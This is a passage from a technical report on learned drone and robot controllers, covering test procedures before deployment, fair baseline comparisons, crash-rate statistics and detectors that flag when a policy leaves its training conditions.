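| Calculated force estimate (DATT) | 50 updates a second, delayed by a filter | Simulated training; no flight data for the estimator | For the estimator, under its assumptions | The estimator has no training range, but the fixed policy can crash |
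| Learned wind or force estimate (Tasim and Sun; Tang and colleagues; Saj and colleagues) | Uses from 0.3 to 30 seconds of history | Large simulated datasets, plus up to ten minutes of real flight | None for the whole controller | Either the estimator or the policy can fail |
| Twelve coefficients (Neural-Fly) | 50 updates a second | 12 minutes of real flight | Limited error, if the drone produces the commanded force at once | Worked at twice the highest training wind, with a smaller advantage |
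| The whole policy (Pan and colleagues) | About 10 to 15 seconds | The last 2 to 5 seconds of flight | None | Recovered from a large push, if the drone survives until the first update |
| A new turbulence model (FALCON) | About nine minutes | Nine minutes in the turbulence itself | None in Caltech's account | Learns in the new conditions, with the wing on a mount |

A fast force estimate is the natural starting point for gusts, and a model like Neural-Fly's is worth the 12 minutes of data it needs if the drone also has to manoeuvre precisely. Retraining suits a lasting change that the existing policy can survive for several seconds. An engineer could combine them, using a fast estimator for gusts and slower retraining for a new payload. Both would then act on the same error, so the combination would need its own stability tests.

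None of these methods adds control authority. An adaptive controller can hold the drone on target in a strengthening wind until the lean or thrust reaches its limit, and the tracking error may stay small almost to that point. The margin left in lean and thrust therefore gives an earlier warning than the tracking error.

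## Testing the controller before deployment

Engineers can test a learned controller in six ways before deployment. They usually start with recorded data, then use simulation, and finish in real wind, so that the early tests catch most faults before they can damage a drone.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on recorded data | Failed training runs, wrong units or signs | How the system behaves once the controller's own commands determine what happens next |
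| Closed-loop simulation | Crashes, oscillations and offsets under the simulated forces | The effect of forces, delays and sensor faults missing from the simulator |
| Sweeps past the training range | Where and how the controller fails in simulation | The exact wind at which the real drone fails |
| Replayed paired disturbances | Which of two controllers does better in the same conditions | Whether either is safe enough |
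| Wind tunnel or fans | The response of the real drone to repeatable wind | Natural gusts and, usually, satellite positioning errors |
| Outdoor flight | How the whole system performs in that day's weather | Performance in other weather, or the rate of rare crashes |

If the engineer retrains the policy, the sequence starts again, because retraining can change the commands in states where the old policy worked.

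### A robot that could not start moving

An offline check runs the policy on recorded observations held out from training and compares its commands with the recorded ones. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* (2026) describes a policy for household tasks that passed this check with low prediction error, but when it ran on a humanoid robot, the robot mostly jittered in place. The policy had learned to use the robot's joint positions to continue whatever motion was under way, but had never learned to start one.

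A policy can match nearly all the recorded commands and still fail when it controls the arm. Suppose that in a recording, an arm starts at rest and then moves at constant speed for 500 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous command matches the recording at every step except the first. If it controls the arm from rest, it keeps repeating a command of zero, so the arm never moves.

The robot's developers responded by hiding the joint positions during part of training, initially 60% of the time, which forced the policy to use the camera images. The account gives no controlled test of this remedy, so it is stronger evidence that the failure occurred than that the remedy worked.

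Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the same problem in 930 trials with a real robot arm that had to put a ball in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its starting position. The recordings could not reveal this failure because the human demonstrator always moved after an initial pause, during which holding still was the correct command. Cutting the pause from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

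Some of the mismatch arose because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps. Comparing SmolVLA and π0.5 is fairer because both predicted 50 steps ahead. After training on 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. When the arm started moving, they succeeded in 71% and 73% of trials. Prediction error was therefore a reasonable guide to performance on the part of the task that the recordings covered.

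Prediction error can track success better when it is scored only at decisive moments. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) counts errors only in the decisive parts of each recording. Across 27 simulated policies, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, where −1 means lower error always went with higher success. When the policies differed in how much data they had trained on, ranking them by ordinary error nearly reversed their order of success. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), prediction loss had almost no correlation (0.08) with a real robot's success at inserting an object.

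For a drone, the decisive moments include the start of a gust and the recovery from a large lean, but recordings of a good controller in light wind contain few of either. An engineer can also test the policy directly by giving it such states and checking whether its commands would bring the drone back. Cowling proposes a similar check for the arm, and recommends using prediction error mainly to decide when to stop training and to spot failed runs.

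### Simulation with realistic motors and delays

In closed-loop simulation, each command affects the next observation, so a policy that cannot start moving fails at once. But the simulator needs realistic motors. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy with motors that responded instantly and without limits, then tested it with motor lag and thrust limits. Its position error was 0.856 m, compared with 0.164 m for a policy trained with the realistic motors. A geometric controller tuned on the simple motors had an error of only 0.234 m in the same test.

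Computing delays can also make a controller fail. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) tested predictive controllers that had 20 ms to calculate each command. Four versions completed a sudden change of target when their commands took effect instantly. The researchers then measured the computing times and replayed them in the simulator. Three versions failed with the delays of a desktop computer, and all four failed with those of a Raspberry Pi. Capping the number of calculation steps at 100 removed all the failures. These controllers used ordinary equations, but a neural network inside a predictive controller adds computing time and can cause the same problem.

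### Sweeping past the training range

Next, the engineer raises the simulated wind in small steps until the controller fails. The steps must be small because failure can be abrupt, as in the earlier one-line system. The engineer should also combine conditions, such as a gust on top of a steady wind with an extra payload, and start some flights away from the target.

Recording the drone's lean and thrust at each failure helps show whether the actuators or the policy reached a limit. The engineer should also record the wind speed at the drone, because a cap in the simulator can keep it below the nominal speed, as may have happened in Tasim and Sun's out-of-range test. Flying each policy in types of wind it did not train on, as Huang did, tests whether it has adapted only to one wind generator.

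The failure point depends on the simulator's drag model. Suppose the simulated drone fails at 20 m/s but the real one has 30% more drag area. With quadratic drag, the real drone experiences the same drag at 20/√1.3, or about 17.5 m/s.

### Replaying the same wind for both controllers

Comparing two controllers in different random winds mixes the difference between the controllers with the difference between the winds. Replaying each wind for both removes much of the second difference:

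variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose each controller's error varies between flights with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9 when both controllers fly in the same winds. The difference between their errors then has a standard deviation of 0.045 m with paired winds and 0.141 m with separate ones, so pairing gives the same precision with a tenth as many flights.

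Dao and colleagues tested several controllers on the same 50 combinations of drone properties, path and outside force. The average error was 0.226 m for a tuned PID controller and 0.238 m for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller based on a linear model. Their separate 95% confidence intervals overlapped, but the paired difference was 0.012 m, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.020 m. In 50 new combinations, the difference fell to 0.005 m and its interval included zero. Pairing makes a comparison more precise for the tested conditions, but new conditions are needed to check whether the result holds more widely.

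If the wind varies from place to place, even replaying it does not expose both drones to exactly the same gusts, because their paths soon differ.

### Giving the conventional controller a fair chance

Kunapuli and colleagues found three ways in which earlier comparisons favoured learned controllers over conventional ones. Researchers optimized the learned controller for the test's objective but tuned the conventional one by hand. They often tuned the conventional controller while the drone hovered, then tested it while the drone followed a path. They also gave many learned controllers advance knowledge of the path but left the corresponding terms out of the conventional controller.

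Each effect was measured in 1,000 simulated trials per controller, in which a drone with a fixed arm followed smooth curves. The best learned controller had a position error of 0.117 m. The table compares this controller with several versions of a geometric controller.

| Geometric controller | Position error | Apparent advantage of the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned gains | 0.167 m | 30% |
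| Gains optimized for hovering | 0.153 m | 24% |
| No advance knowledge of the path | 0.318 m | 63% |
| An integral term instead of that knowledge | 0.350 m | 67% |
| All three asymmetries removed | 0.136 m | 14% |

Advance knowledge of the path made the largest difference. Without it, the learned controller's error rose to 0.406 m, worse than the geometric controller's 0.318 m.

With all three asymmetries removed, the geometric controller scored slightly higher than the learned controller on the objective both had optimized (13.79 against 13.62 out of 15). On a plain quadrotor, the learned controller kept a clearer lead, with a higher score and an error of 0.119 m against 0.158 m. Much of its advantage came from correcting large initial errors faster. When the drone with the arm had 0.79 seconds to reach a thrown ball, the learned controller caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller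 caught 30%. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%.

Although these tests had no wind and so cannot guide an operator's choice of controller for a windy site, they do show that a poor baseline can account for most of a reported improvement. Dao and colleagues found a similar effect among conventional controllers. When they tried 12 settings for each of four controllers, a sliding-mode controller moved from last place to first and its error fell from 1.105 m to 0.115 m. In new conditions, its lead over PID disappeared when they narrowed the search range for one of its gains.

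A fair comparison therefore needs the following:

- Optimize every controller for the same objective, and report the number of settings tried and their ranges.
- Tune every controller on the same kinds of path and wind, then test it on new draws.
- Give every controller the same advance knowledge of the path and the same sensor data.
- If the test includes steady wind, include a baseline with an integral term or a disturbance estimator.
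- Simulate motor lag, thrust limits and measured computing times.
- Report crashes before comparing tracking errors.

### From fans to open air

An engineer can test the real drone in repeatable wind using a wind tunnel or a bank of fans. The first flights should use low wind and a net, with a pilot or a simpler controller ready to take over. The engineer can check the simulator early by measuring how far the drone leans in a steady wind. By the earlier calculation, Tasim and Sun's drone should lean about 7.5 degrees in a 12 m/s wind. If the real drone leaned 10 degrees, its drag would be about a third higher than the simulator's, and the engineer should correct the model before raising the wind speed.

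Indoor tests that track the drone with external cameras don't measure how well the controller copes with satellite positioning errors. The fans used to simulate wind also produce narrow jets, so the drone may leave the wind as soon as it drifts.

Outdoor flights also test the controller in natural gusts and with the drone's own navigation, but testers cannot reproduce a particular gust. They can partly make up for this by recording the wind and using it to simulate the same flight.

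### An eight-rotor drone with the wrong heading

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (2024), Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas made this comparison with a drone weighing about 10 kg. Their learned policy corrected for wind by changing a conventional controller's target velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. They flew four E-shaped routes and one longer route. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift at a fixed altitude, then simulated the flights in that wind with added turbulence.

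On the E-shaped routes, the real drone was 1.18 m from its path on average, compared with 0.49 m in simulation. It was more than 2 m from the path 15.9% of the time, while the simulated drone never strayed that far. No real flight left a corridor extending 5 m to either side of the path, but the longer one reached 4.99 m.

Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measurement in real and simulated flights to find which ones differed. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The drone's heading differed noticeably because the drone always faced the same way in simulation, while the real autopilot turned it towards each waypoint. The estimated wind forces also differed, probably because the estimator gave them relative to the drone's body.

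The researchers used two neural networks trained on simulated flights to find where on the route the real flights differed most from the simulation. One network compressed and reconstructed each set of measurements, and the other predicted the next state. Both made their largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. The reconstruction errors fell sharply when the researchers left out the heading and its rate of change.

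The heading is a plausible cause of the extra deviation, but Coursey and colleagues did not repeat the flights with a fixed heading to confirm it. The real drone's airframe and low-level controller also differed from those in the simulation. The wind was light, at about 1 m/s in one example flight and 4 m/s in another, so the flights are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in strong wind. Still, an engineer can check for a mismatch in an autopilot setting before the first flight.

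### How many flights without a crash are enough

If a controller crashes with probability p on each independent flight, the chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest crash rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 flights without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, or about one crash in 17 flights. Dao and colleagues give 7.1% for the same record because they use a two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail. In their tests, the sliding-mode controller with its original gains had no failures in 50 simulated flights, then failed in 2 of 50 new ones. A controller with a true failure rate of 2% has a 36% chance of completing 50 flights without a failure.

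The same formula gives the number of flights needed to support a stricter claim. Allowing for one crash increases the number:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Flights needed with no crash | Flights needed with one crash |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 crash in 20 flights | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1 crash in 100 flights | 299 | 473 |
| At most 1 crash in 1,000 flights | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At five minutes each, 2,995 flights take about 250 hours. A controller that barely meets the claim will almost always fail this test. Even one that crashes once in 10,000 flights has only a 74% chance of completing all 2,995 without a crash.

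These numbers assume independent flights. In Huang's tests, for example, each set of 50 flights came from only five policies. If none of 50 such flights ends in a crash, an engineer who deploys one of those policies has only ten flights of that policy, which allow a crash rate of up to 26%. For a claim about the training method in general, the ten flights of each policy are correlated. The effective number of independent flights is roughly

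n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of flights per policy and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0.2, the 50 flights count as about 18 and the limit rises from 5.8% to about 15%. Replaying the same wind with the same policy in a deterministic simulator adds no information at all. Real flights on one afternoon also share their weather.

The limit on the crash rate also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 5% of 2,995 flights are in strong wind, only about 150 flights test it, and even if none of them crashes, the crash rate in strong wind could still be 2%. Thousands of simulated flights can reveal failures, but they measure the crash rate only in the simulator. An engineer who expects trouble in strong wind should therefore schedule more real flights near the intended wind limit and report their results separately.

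### How averages hide crashes

Suppose a drone makes 100 flights with one controller, with an error of 0.20 m on 99 of them and a crash on the other. If the crash ends the recording early, that flight's error might be only 0.50 m, which gives an average of 0.203 m. A second controller with an error of 0.25 m on every flight and no crashes would look worse. Leaving out the crashed flight would lower the first controller's average further, to 0.20 m. Dao and colleagues therefore report the number of flights each controller completed first and its error second, and rank errors using complete flights only.

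If recording continues after a drone is lost, the average can be distorted in the other direction. Suppose a baseline controller has an error of 1.2 m on 95 flights but drifts away on the other five, with an error of 60 m on each. Its average error is 4.14 m. A learned controller with an error of 1.0 m on every flight then has a 76% lower average, although its error is only 17% lower on a typical flight. Much of Tasim and Sun's out-of-range gain arose this way.

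A learned controller's percentage improvement over a baseline can rise while the learned controller gets worse. If its error grows from 1.0 m to 1.3 m as the wind strengthens, but the baseline's grows from 2 m to 10 m, the reported improvement rises from 50% to 87%. Reporting each controller's median error, worst error and number of lost drones at each wind speed shows how much each one degrades.

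## Signals that show a model has left its training conditions

Tests before deployment cannot include every wind condition, so an engineer may add a detector, a program that calculates a score during operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some scores compare the current state with the training states, some compare a learned model's prediction with what happened, and some measure how much the policy's proposed commands vary.

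### Distance from the training states

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a state x lies from the mean μ of the training states, relative to their spread:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. With one variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Wind causes a steady lean without sideways acceleration, which the covariance in the Mahalanobis distance D helps to detect. Suppose lean and acceleration have a correlation of 0.95 in still-air training data. A lean two standard deviations above average gives D = 2.0 if the acceleration is also two above average. If the acceleration is average, the same lean gives D = 6.4, even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

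The formula treats the training data as a single elliptical cloud. If a drone trained only on fast flights to the left and to the right, hovering would sit at the mean velocity and score close to zero, although the data contain no hovering. A density estimate avoids this by measuring how closely the n training states xᵢ crowd around the current one:

score = −log[ 1/(n × hᵐ) × sum of K((x − xᵢ)/h) ]

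K is a bump-shaped function, h sets its width and m is the number of variables. A simpler score averages the distances to the nearest few training states. Both scores need much more data as m grows. For example, dividing each of 12 variables into ten intervals gives a trillion cells, almost all of which will contain no training states.

None of these scores responds to a change that leaves the states looking normal. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give delayed sensor readings as an example in *OOD-RL-Bench*. A reading from ten steps ago is still an ordinary state, so its distance from the training data is small even though the policy is acting on old information.

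With camera images, engineers usually calculate distance from the training data using a network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that this tests whether the features are unusual, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A network trained only on normal data may discard the features that would distinguish inputs inside that distribution from those outside it.

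### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Its training minimizes the rebuilding error on normal data, and the same error serves as the score in operation:

E = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖²

In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) tested two such signals on a simulated particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. Their autoencoder compressed 16,000 values describing the beam's shape into three numbers. They then moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The autoencoder's reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance of the three numbers both rose as the magnet moved, although the autoencoder did not receive the magnet's position as input.

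The distance score rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. If these are squared distances, as in the paper's formula, the separation is weak, because samples from the reference distribution, a three-dimensional standard normal, have squared distances above 5 about 17% of the time.

Reconstruction error can also be low far from the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct distant anomalies perfectly. For example, a linear autoencoder trained on the lean and acceleration data above can compress each pair into one number, its position along the line on which the two rise together. A lean and an acceleration ten times larger than any in training have no reconstruction error if they lie on that line, but their Mahalanobis distance is very large. A steady lean with no acceleration lies off the line, so this autoencoder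 would detect it.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models trained on different random samples of the same data. For M dynamics models, the score is the spread of their predictions:

V = (1/M) × sum of ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

Here ŝₘ is the next state that model m predicts and s̄ is the average prediction. The predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ where the data are sparse. Computing the score doesn't require measuring the outcome, so the controller can check a command before issuing it.

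The models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. When a gust first reaches a hovering drone, the state and the command are both ordinary, so models trained in still air will all predict the still-air result.

### Prediction residuals

The prediction residual, the measured next state minus the predicted one, responds to that gust at once. Mittag and colleagues describe a variant for noisy systems, in which each model in an ensemble predicts a probability distribution instead of a single state. The detector draws several predictions from each model and scores only the closest:

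score = smallest value of ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² over all the draws

where s′ is the measured next state and ŝ′ is one draw. A high score means that no draw came near the measurement. This prevents many false alarms from noise, but a small, persistent push can stay hidden within the spread of the draws.

The earlier one-line system, next x = 1.1x + u + d, shows how early a residual can appear. Its policy trained on x between −1 and 1. Suppose the dynamics model is exactly right except that it leaves out the disturbance d. Starting from x = 0, the system behaves as follows:

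| Step | x with d = 0.6 | Residual | Outside training range? | x with d = 0.4 | Residual | Outside training range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | No | 0.40 | 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.6 | No | 0.60 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.4 | No |
| 10 | 2.05 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.4 | No |

With d = 0.6, the residual is 0.6 from the first step onward, but a check on x shows nothing unusual until the third step, after the runaway has begun.

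With d = 0.4, the residual is also large compared with its training value of zero, but the controller still works and x settles at 0.8. A nonzero residual therefore shows that conditions have changed, but not that the controller is about to fail. Failure depends on the policy's gain and training range, which are not used to compute the residual.

Learned policies can also control real drones despite large, unexpected disturbances. In tests reported in *RAPTOR* (2025), a learned policy recovered after someone poked the drone and tilted it by more than 90 degrees. It also kept the drone flying in wind from a strong fan and with a tool resting on top. A dynamics model without these forces would have had large residuals each time.

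A policy can also fail without any residual. When the household robot in the previous section jittered in place, an accurate dynamics model would have predicted the jitter from the commands the robot received.

### A world model kept running after training

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a residual detector from the world model in DreamerV3. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy together with a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. Engineers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running beside the policy.

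At each step, the world model encodes the current observation and the policy chooses a command. The model predicts the next state, the policy chooses a command for that predicted state, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. Once those steps have passed in reality, the detector compares the predicted observations x̂ with the measured ones:

error = (1/16) × sum of |x̂ − x| over the 16 steps

It calculates a reward error in the same way. The full score is available only after the last of the 16 steps, which at 50 steps a second would be 0.32 seconds after the prediction.

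In the first simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps with a smoothed observation error of 2 or less. Domberg and Schildbach then increased gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to rise, and the error increased with each fall.

The second simulation used a robot arm that picks up a ball and holds it at a target. The error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm picked up the ball, then fell to about 0.4 while it held the ball in place. At step 480, the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a faulty actuator, and the error rose to about 1.0, more than double its level during the hold but below the peak from normal operation. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during the pick-up.

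Individual variables were more informative than the average error. The fault was in the elbow, and the elbow's rotation speed showed the largest mismatch, while the wrist's rotation speed showed little change. Domberg and Schildbach report that some other changes were visible in single variables but indistinguishable from noise in the average error.

They also trained a policy to fly a 600 g quadcopter around the corners of a one-metre square. In simulation, the observation error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force struck the drone, then peaked above 0.5 and returned to normal once the drone had rebalanced. In the real flight, someone hit the drone with a broomstick. The error again peaked clearly and then fell, but its baseline was higher and fluctuated more because the simulator did not match the real drone exactly. The vertical velocity lagged behind its prediction throughout the flight,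 probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

The signal responds to abrupt changes in these demonstrations, but they don't show how well an alarm based on it would work. Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rate, and false alarms are more likely in real flight, where the baseline is noisier.

The method also assumes that, because the policy and the world model learn from the same data, a noticeable model error coincides with a situation too unfamiliar for the policy to handle. They did not test this assumption, and their flight gives a reason to doubt it, since the drone kept flying its square despite the persistent error in vertical velocity. They caution that a prediction error does not directly measure safety and needs further interpretation.

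The errors helped move the policy from simulation to the real drone by quickly revealing flipped coordinate axes, mismatched control outputs and delays in the sensor readings.

### How a steady wind would appear

Wind can last for the whole flight, unlike a brief disturbance such as a broomstick strike. When a drone settles into a steady lean, as it does under Tasim and Sun's baseline controller, a world model trained in still air would keep predicting that the drone will accelerate upwind. The model's error would rise to a new level and stay there, much like the error in vertical velocity on the real drone.

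In a steady wind, an alarm triggered by sudden peaks above the recent average would soon stop sounding, because the wind would raise that average. An alarm with a fixed threshold might sound for the whole flight, even if the drone is holding its position well.

Predicting further ahead makes a weak wind easier to detect. At 50 steps a second, a wind that accelerates the aircraft at 2 m/s² changes its velocity by 0.04 m/s in one step and by 0.64 m/s in 16. The average velocity error over the 16 steps would be about 0.34 m/s, ignoring any corrections the policy makes during the predicted flight.

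Keeping the sign of the error also makes a push easier to detect. Suppose one-step predictions of velocity have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The same push raises the average absolute error only from 0.040 to 0.052 m/s, because random errors already contribute to that average. The signed average rises from zero to 0.040 m/s, and its random variation over one second of flight is only about 0.007 m/s if the errors are independent. Domberg and Schildbach take absolute values before averaging, which discards the sign.

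*Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) separates a drone's residual into steady effects that an online learner should adapt to, such as a wind field or a payload, and short events that it should not learn from, such as a gust strike. A single measurement contains only the sum of the two, so in the first few steps a detector cannot tell from the size of the residual whether a push will last.

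### A model that barely responds to commands

A learned model can make unfamiliar commands look safe. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, found this in world models of the same DreamerV3 family. They trained a model only on collision-free simulated drives around an obstacle. Nearly all the commands in the data near the obstacle therefore steered away from it, and the model learned to predict the next state almost regardless of the command.

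The one-line system can reproduce the problem. Without a disturbance, and with u = −0.6x in every recording, the data follow next x = 0.5x. A model that learns this rule fits the recordings perfectly without using u. If a planner then considers the command u = 0.6 at x = 0.8, the model predicts 0.4, an ordinary state, but the true result is 1.48. A distance check on the predicted state finds nothing unusual, and all the models in an ensemble that learned this rule would predict 0.4.

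Yu and colleagues proved when this must happen. Let δ be the distance between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose the true next state changes by at least mδ and the predicted one by at most Lδ, with L smaller than m. The detector's score changes by at most K times the change in the prediction, and the recorded command scores γ below the alarm threshold. If the model's error at the recorded command is ε, then every new command with

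(E + ε)/(m − L) < δ ≤ γ/(K × L)

passes the check despite a prediction error greater than E, as long as δ stays within the region where these limits hold. For example, with m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, any command between 0.5 and 1 away from the recorded one passes with an error above 0.4.

The remedy adds a training penalty when the prediction changes too little with the command, but only where the data are dense. To test it, a detector rejected commands from a random driver. The table shows how often the vehicle avoided a collision in 200 simulated trials and in tests on a real robot moving at 0.5 m/s. Flow matching is a learned score that maps predicted states onto a normal distribution and measures how far each one lands from the centre.

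| Score used to reject commands | Simulation, original model | Simulation, with penalty | Real robot, original model | Real robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

Yu and colleagues report 50 trials on the real robot, but exactly 50 trials cannot produce results of 15% or 75%, so the largest improvement is hard to assess. The change is in the same direction in all six comparisons. The penalty makes the model respond to commands but does not ensure that it responds correctly, so the penalty improves detection more reliably than prediction.

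This blind spot affects checks made before a command takes effect. In the one-line example, a residual would reveal the error of 1.08 one step later. That helps only if the system can still recover, and by then the command may have already steered it into an obstacle.

### Variation in the policy's commands

Many recent policies for robot arms are generative, meaning they randomly sample a short sequence of future commands instead of calculating a single answer. A detector can draw several sequences for the same observation and measure how much they differ.

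Variance is a poor way to distinguish samples split between clear choices from samples spread evenly. Suppose half the samples steer an arm one unit to the left of an obstacle and half steer it one unit to the right. Their variance is 1, although both plans are sound. Samples spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a variance of only about 0.33, but many of them hit the obstacle. Entropy ranks these cases correctly. It is the sum of −p × log p over a set of bins, where p is the share of samples in each bin and log is the natural logarithm. With ten bins, entropy is 0.69 for the two clear choices and 2.30 for the even spread.

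FIPER, the method introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines this entropy with a novelty score for observations:

novelty = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

FIPER trains one network to copy the output of another, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The copy tends to be less accurate on new observations, so its error serves as one of two scores. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

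In three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. On average, it raised the alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run length. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, with the same type of threshold, the method caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful runs. Most of the unfamiliar observations in successful runs were evidently harmless, and requiring both unfamiliar observations and uncertain commands removed many of those false alarms.

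Sentinel, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, instead checks whether successive plans are consistent. The policy plans several commands, carries out the first few and plans again, so two successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel measures the statistical distance between their distributions over the shared steps and adds up these distances:

score = sum of distance(old plan, new plan) over the run so far

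A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high score. Because the score misses a policy that steadily carries out the wrong plan, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that interprets images and text, to check from video of the robot whether the task is progressing. Either check can trigger the alarm.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, Agia and colleagues changed the box's size until the policy succeeded only 41% of the time. Detectors based on the novelty of the camera images flagged every successful run as well as the failures. The consistency score detected 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. In tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted, it detected only 44% of failures, but adding the video check raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, the two checks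 together detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes, though ten failures are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 74%.

FIPER's novelty score raises many false alarms, so FIPER requires a second signal to confirm it. Sentinel's two checks look for different failures and each raises few false alarms, so either one is enough to raise an alarm. In the chair task, Sentinel's consistency score caught eight of the ten failures and its video check caught nine, but requiring both would have caught only seven.

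Summing scores over a whole run often gives failed runs higher totals because they last longer than successful ones, even if each step looks normal. In the FIPER experiments, this difference in length explained much of the accuracy of cumulative scores and made their alarms late.

Both methods work better on some policies than on others. In *ReAP*, which proposes a competing method, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested FIPER and Sentinel's consistency score on newer robot policies. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. On three real tasks, FIPER scored 51% to 80% and the consistency score 55% to 72%.

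### From robot arms to fast drones

A drone leaves much less time for such checks. Liu and colleagues found that each check with either FIPER or the consistency score took about 224 ms on a data-centre graphics processor, including the time to run the policy. In that time, a drone that issues 50 commands a second would send 11, and the 8 m/s wind in Huang's tests would add about 1.8 m/s to the speed of the 27 g drone. Sentinel's video check is slower, taking 14 seconds on average to respond.

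Sampling a large policy repeatedly takes up much of that time, and a drone's policy is usually far smaller. However, many drone policies output a single deterministic command and no plan, so there are no samples or plans to compare. An engineer could instead train several policies and measure how much their commands differ. A predictive controller makes a new plan at every step, so comparing successive plans would take little extra computation. But a gust should change the plan, and a detector that treats every change as a fault would raise an alarm when the controller is responding correctly.

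Command variation also does not reveal the runaway in the one-line system. Beyond x = 1, the policy issues −0.6 every time while x grows without limit, so a rule that required both novelty and varying commands would never raise an alarm.

For fast systems, it is more promising to combine the residual with the demand it places on the controller. In the one-line system, a lasting disturbance d moves the resting point to 2d. A residual of 0.4 predicts that x will settle at 0.8, inside the training range, and a residual of 0.6 predicts 1.2, outside it. This separates the two cases at the first step, provided the disturbance lasts. On a drone, the same calculation converts a residual acceleration into a lean angle. A steady residual of 5.2 m/s² requires a lean of about 28 degrees, which the engineer can compare with the leans in the training data and the drone's limit.

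## Setting the alarm threshold and checking the detector

The detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold chosen by an engineer. A threshold that is too low causes more false alarms than anyone can act on, while one that is too high delays or prevents the alarm. The engineer sets the threshold using clean data, which are recordings from conditions that should not trigger an alarm. If the drone should fly through a light breeze without an alarm, the clean data must include flights in light breezes.

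### From clean flights to a threshold

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) introduced the ACTI detector in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* and followed a procedure that suits most scores. For each policy, they divided 90 clean simulated runs into four sets: 30 to fit the models, 20 to learn how the score normally varies over a run, 20 to set the threshold and 20 to test the result. The sets must be separate because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data it was fitted to, so a threshold based on those errors would be too low for new flights. All the data from a flight should go into the same set, since neighbouring moments are nearly identical.

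Many scores rise and fall during normal operation, as they did for Domberg and Schildbach's robot arm, so a single threshold can miss faults in the quieter phases. Mittag and colleagues record the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the raw score i at each step t of the clean runs, then convert each new score to

z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Compared with a single mean and standard deviation for the whole run, this profile shortened the average detection delay by 16 steps.

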